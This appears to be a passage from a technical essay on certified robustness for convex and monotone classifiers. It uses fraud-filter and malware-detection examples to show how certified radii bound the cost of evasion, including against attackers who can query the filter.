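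The convex certificate can handle both extremes. The weighted radius described earlier divides the score by the largest ratio of slope to weight, |sᵢ|/aᵢ. A feature that the attacker must leave alone drops out of this maximum. If the attacker can change a feature freely, the formula gives no positive radius unless that feature's slope is zero.

For example, suppose a filter gives a fraudulent insurance claim a score of 6. The tangent plane at that claim falls by 2 for every $1,000 the claimant removes from the claim, and by 0.5 for every supporting document the claimant forges, at $500 each. Spending $1,000 on forgeries therefore lowers the plane by only 1. If these are the only features the claimant can change, getting the claim through costs at least $3,000, which an operator can compare with what the fraud would earn.

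Many changes are much easier to make in one direction than the other. For example, adding junk to a program is much easier than removing its working code. A convex score can account for this difference if it is also monotone, which is the case when all the network's weights are nonnegative, including those on the input. No slope is then negative, so raising features can't lower the tangent plane. If the score is 6 and the largest slope is 2, the attacker has to reduce features by at least 3 in total to bring the score to zero, however much they raise others. This would partly answer the objection by Gimenez and colleagues, because the guarantee would cover an attacker who can raise features without limit and lower some of them a little.

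Requiring a classifier to be both convex and monotone would restrict it further, and the performance of the monotone detectors suggests that this could lower its accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues cite the 2021 work on convex networks by Sivaprasad and colleagues as the source of their monotone network, but they don't compute any certified radii.

The 2023 experiments did not test whether norm certificates help against fraud or in network traffic. In network traffic, an attacker may be free to send extra packets but unable to shrink the data being stolen, so a plain l1 ball could be as unsuitable as it is for raw bytes. Someone who knows what attackers in that field can change would have to decide how heavily to weight each change.

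### Attackers who can query the filter

Convexity also helps attackers who can query the filter. As described earlier, Nelson and colleagues showed that such attackers can find a near-minimal evasion with polynomially many queries. Their result assumes the attacker can submit any point in the feature space, which is harder when each input must be a working program. A valid certificate still holds, because even the smallest evasion must lie at or beyond the certified radius.
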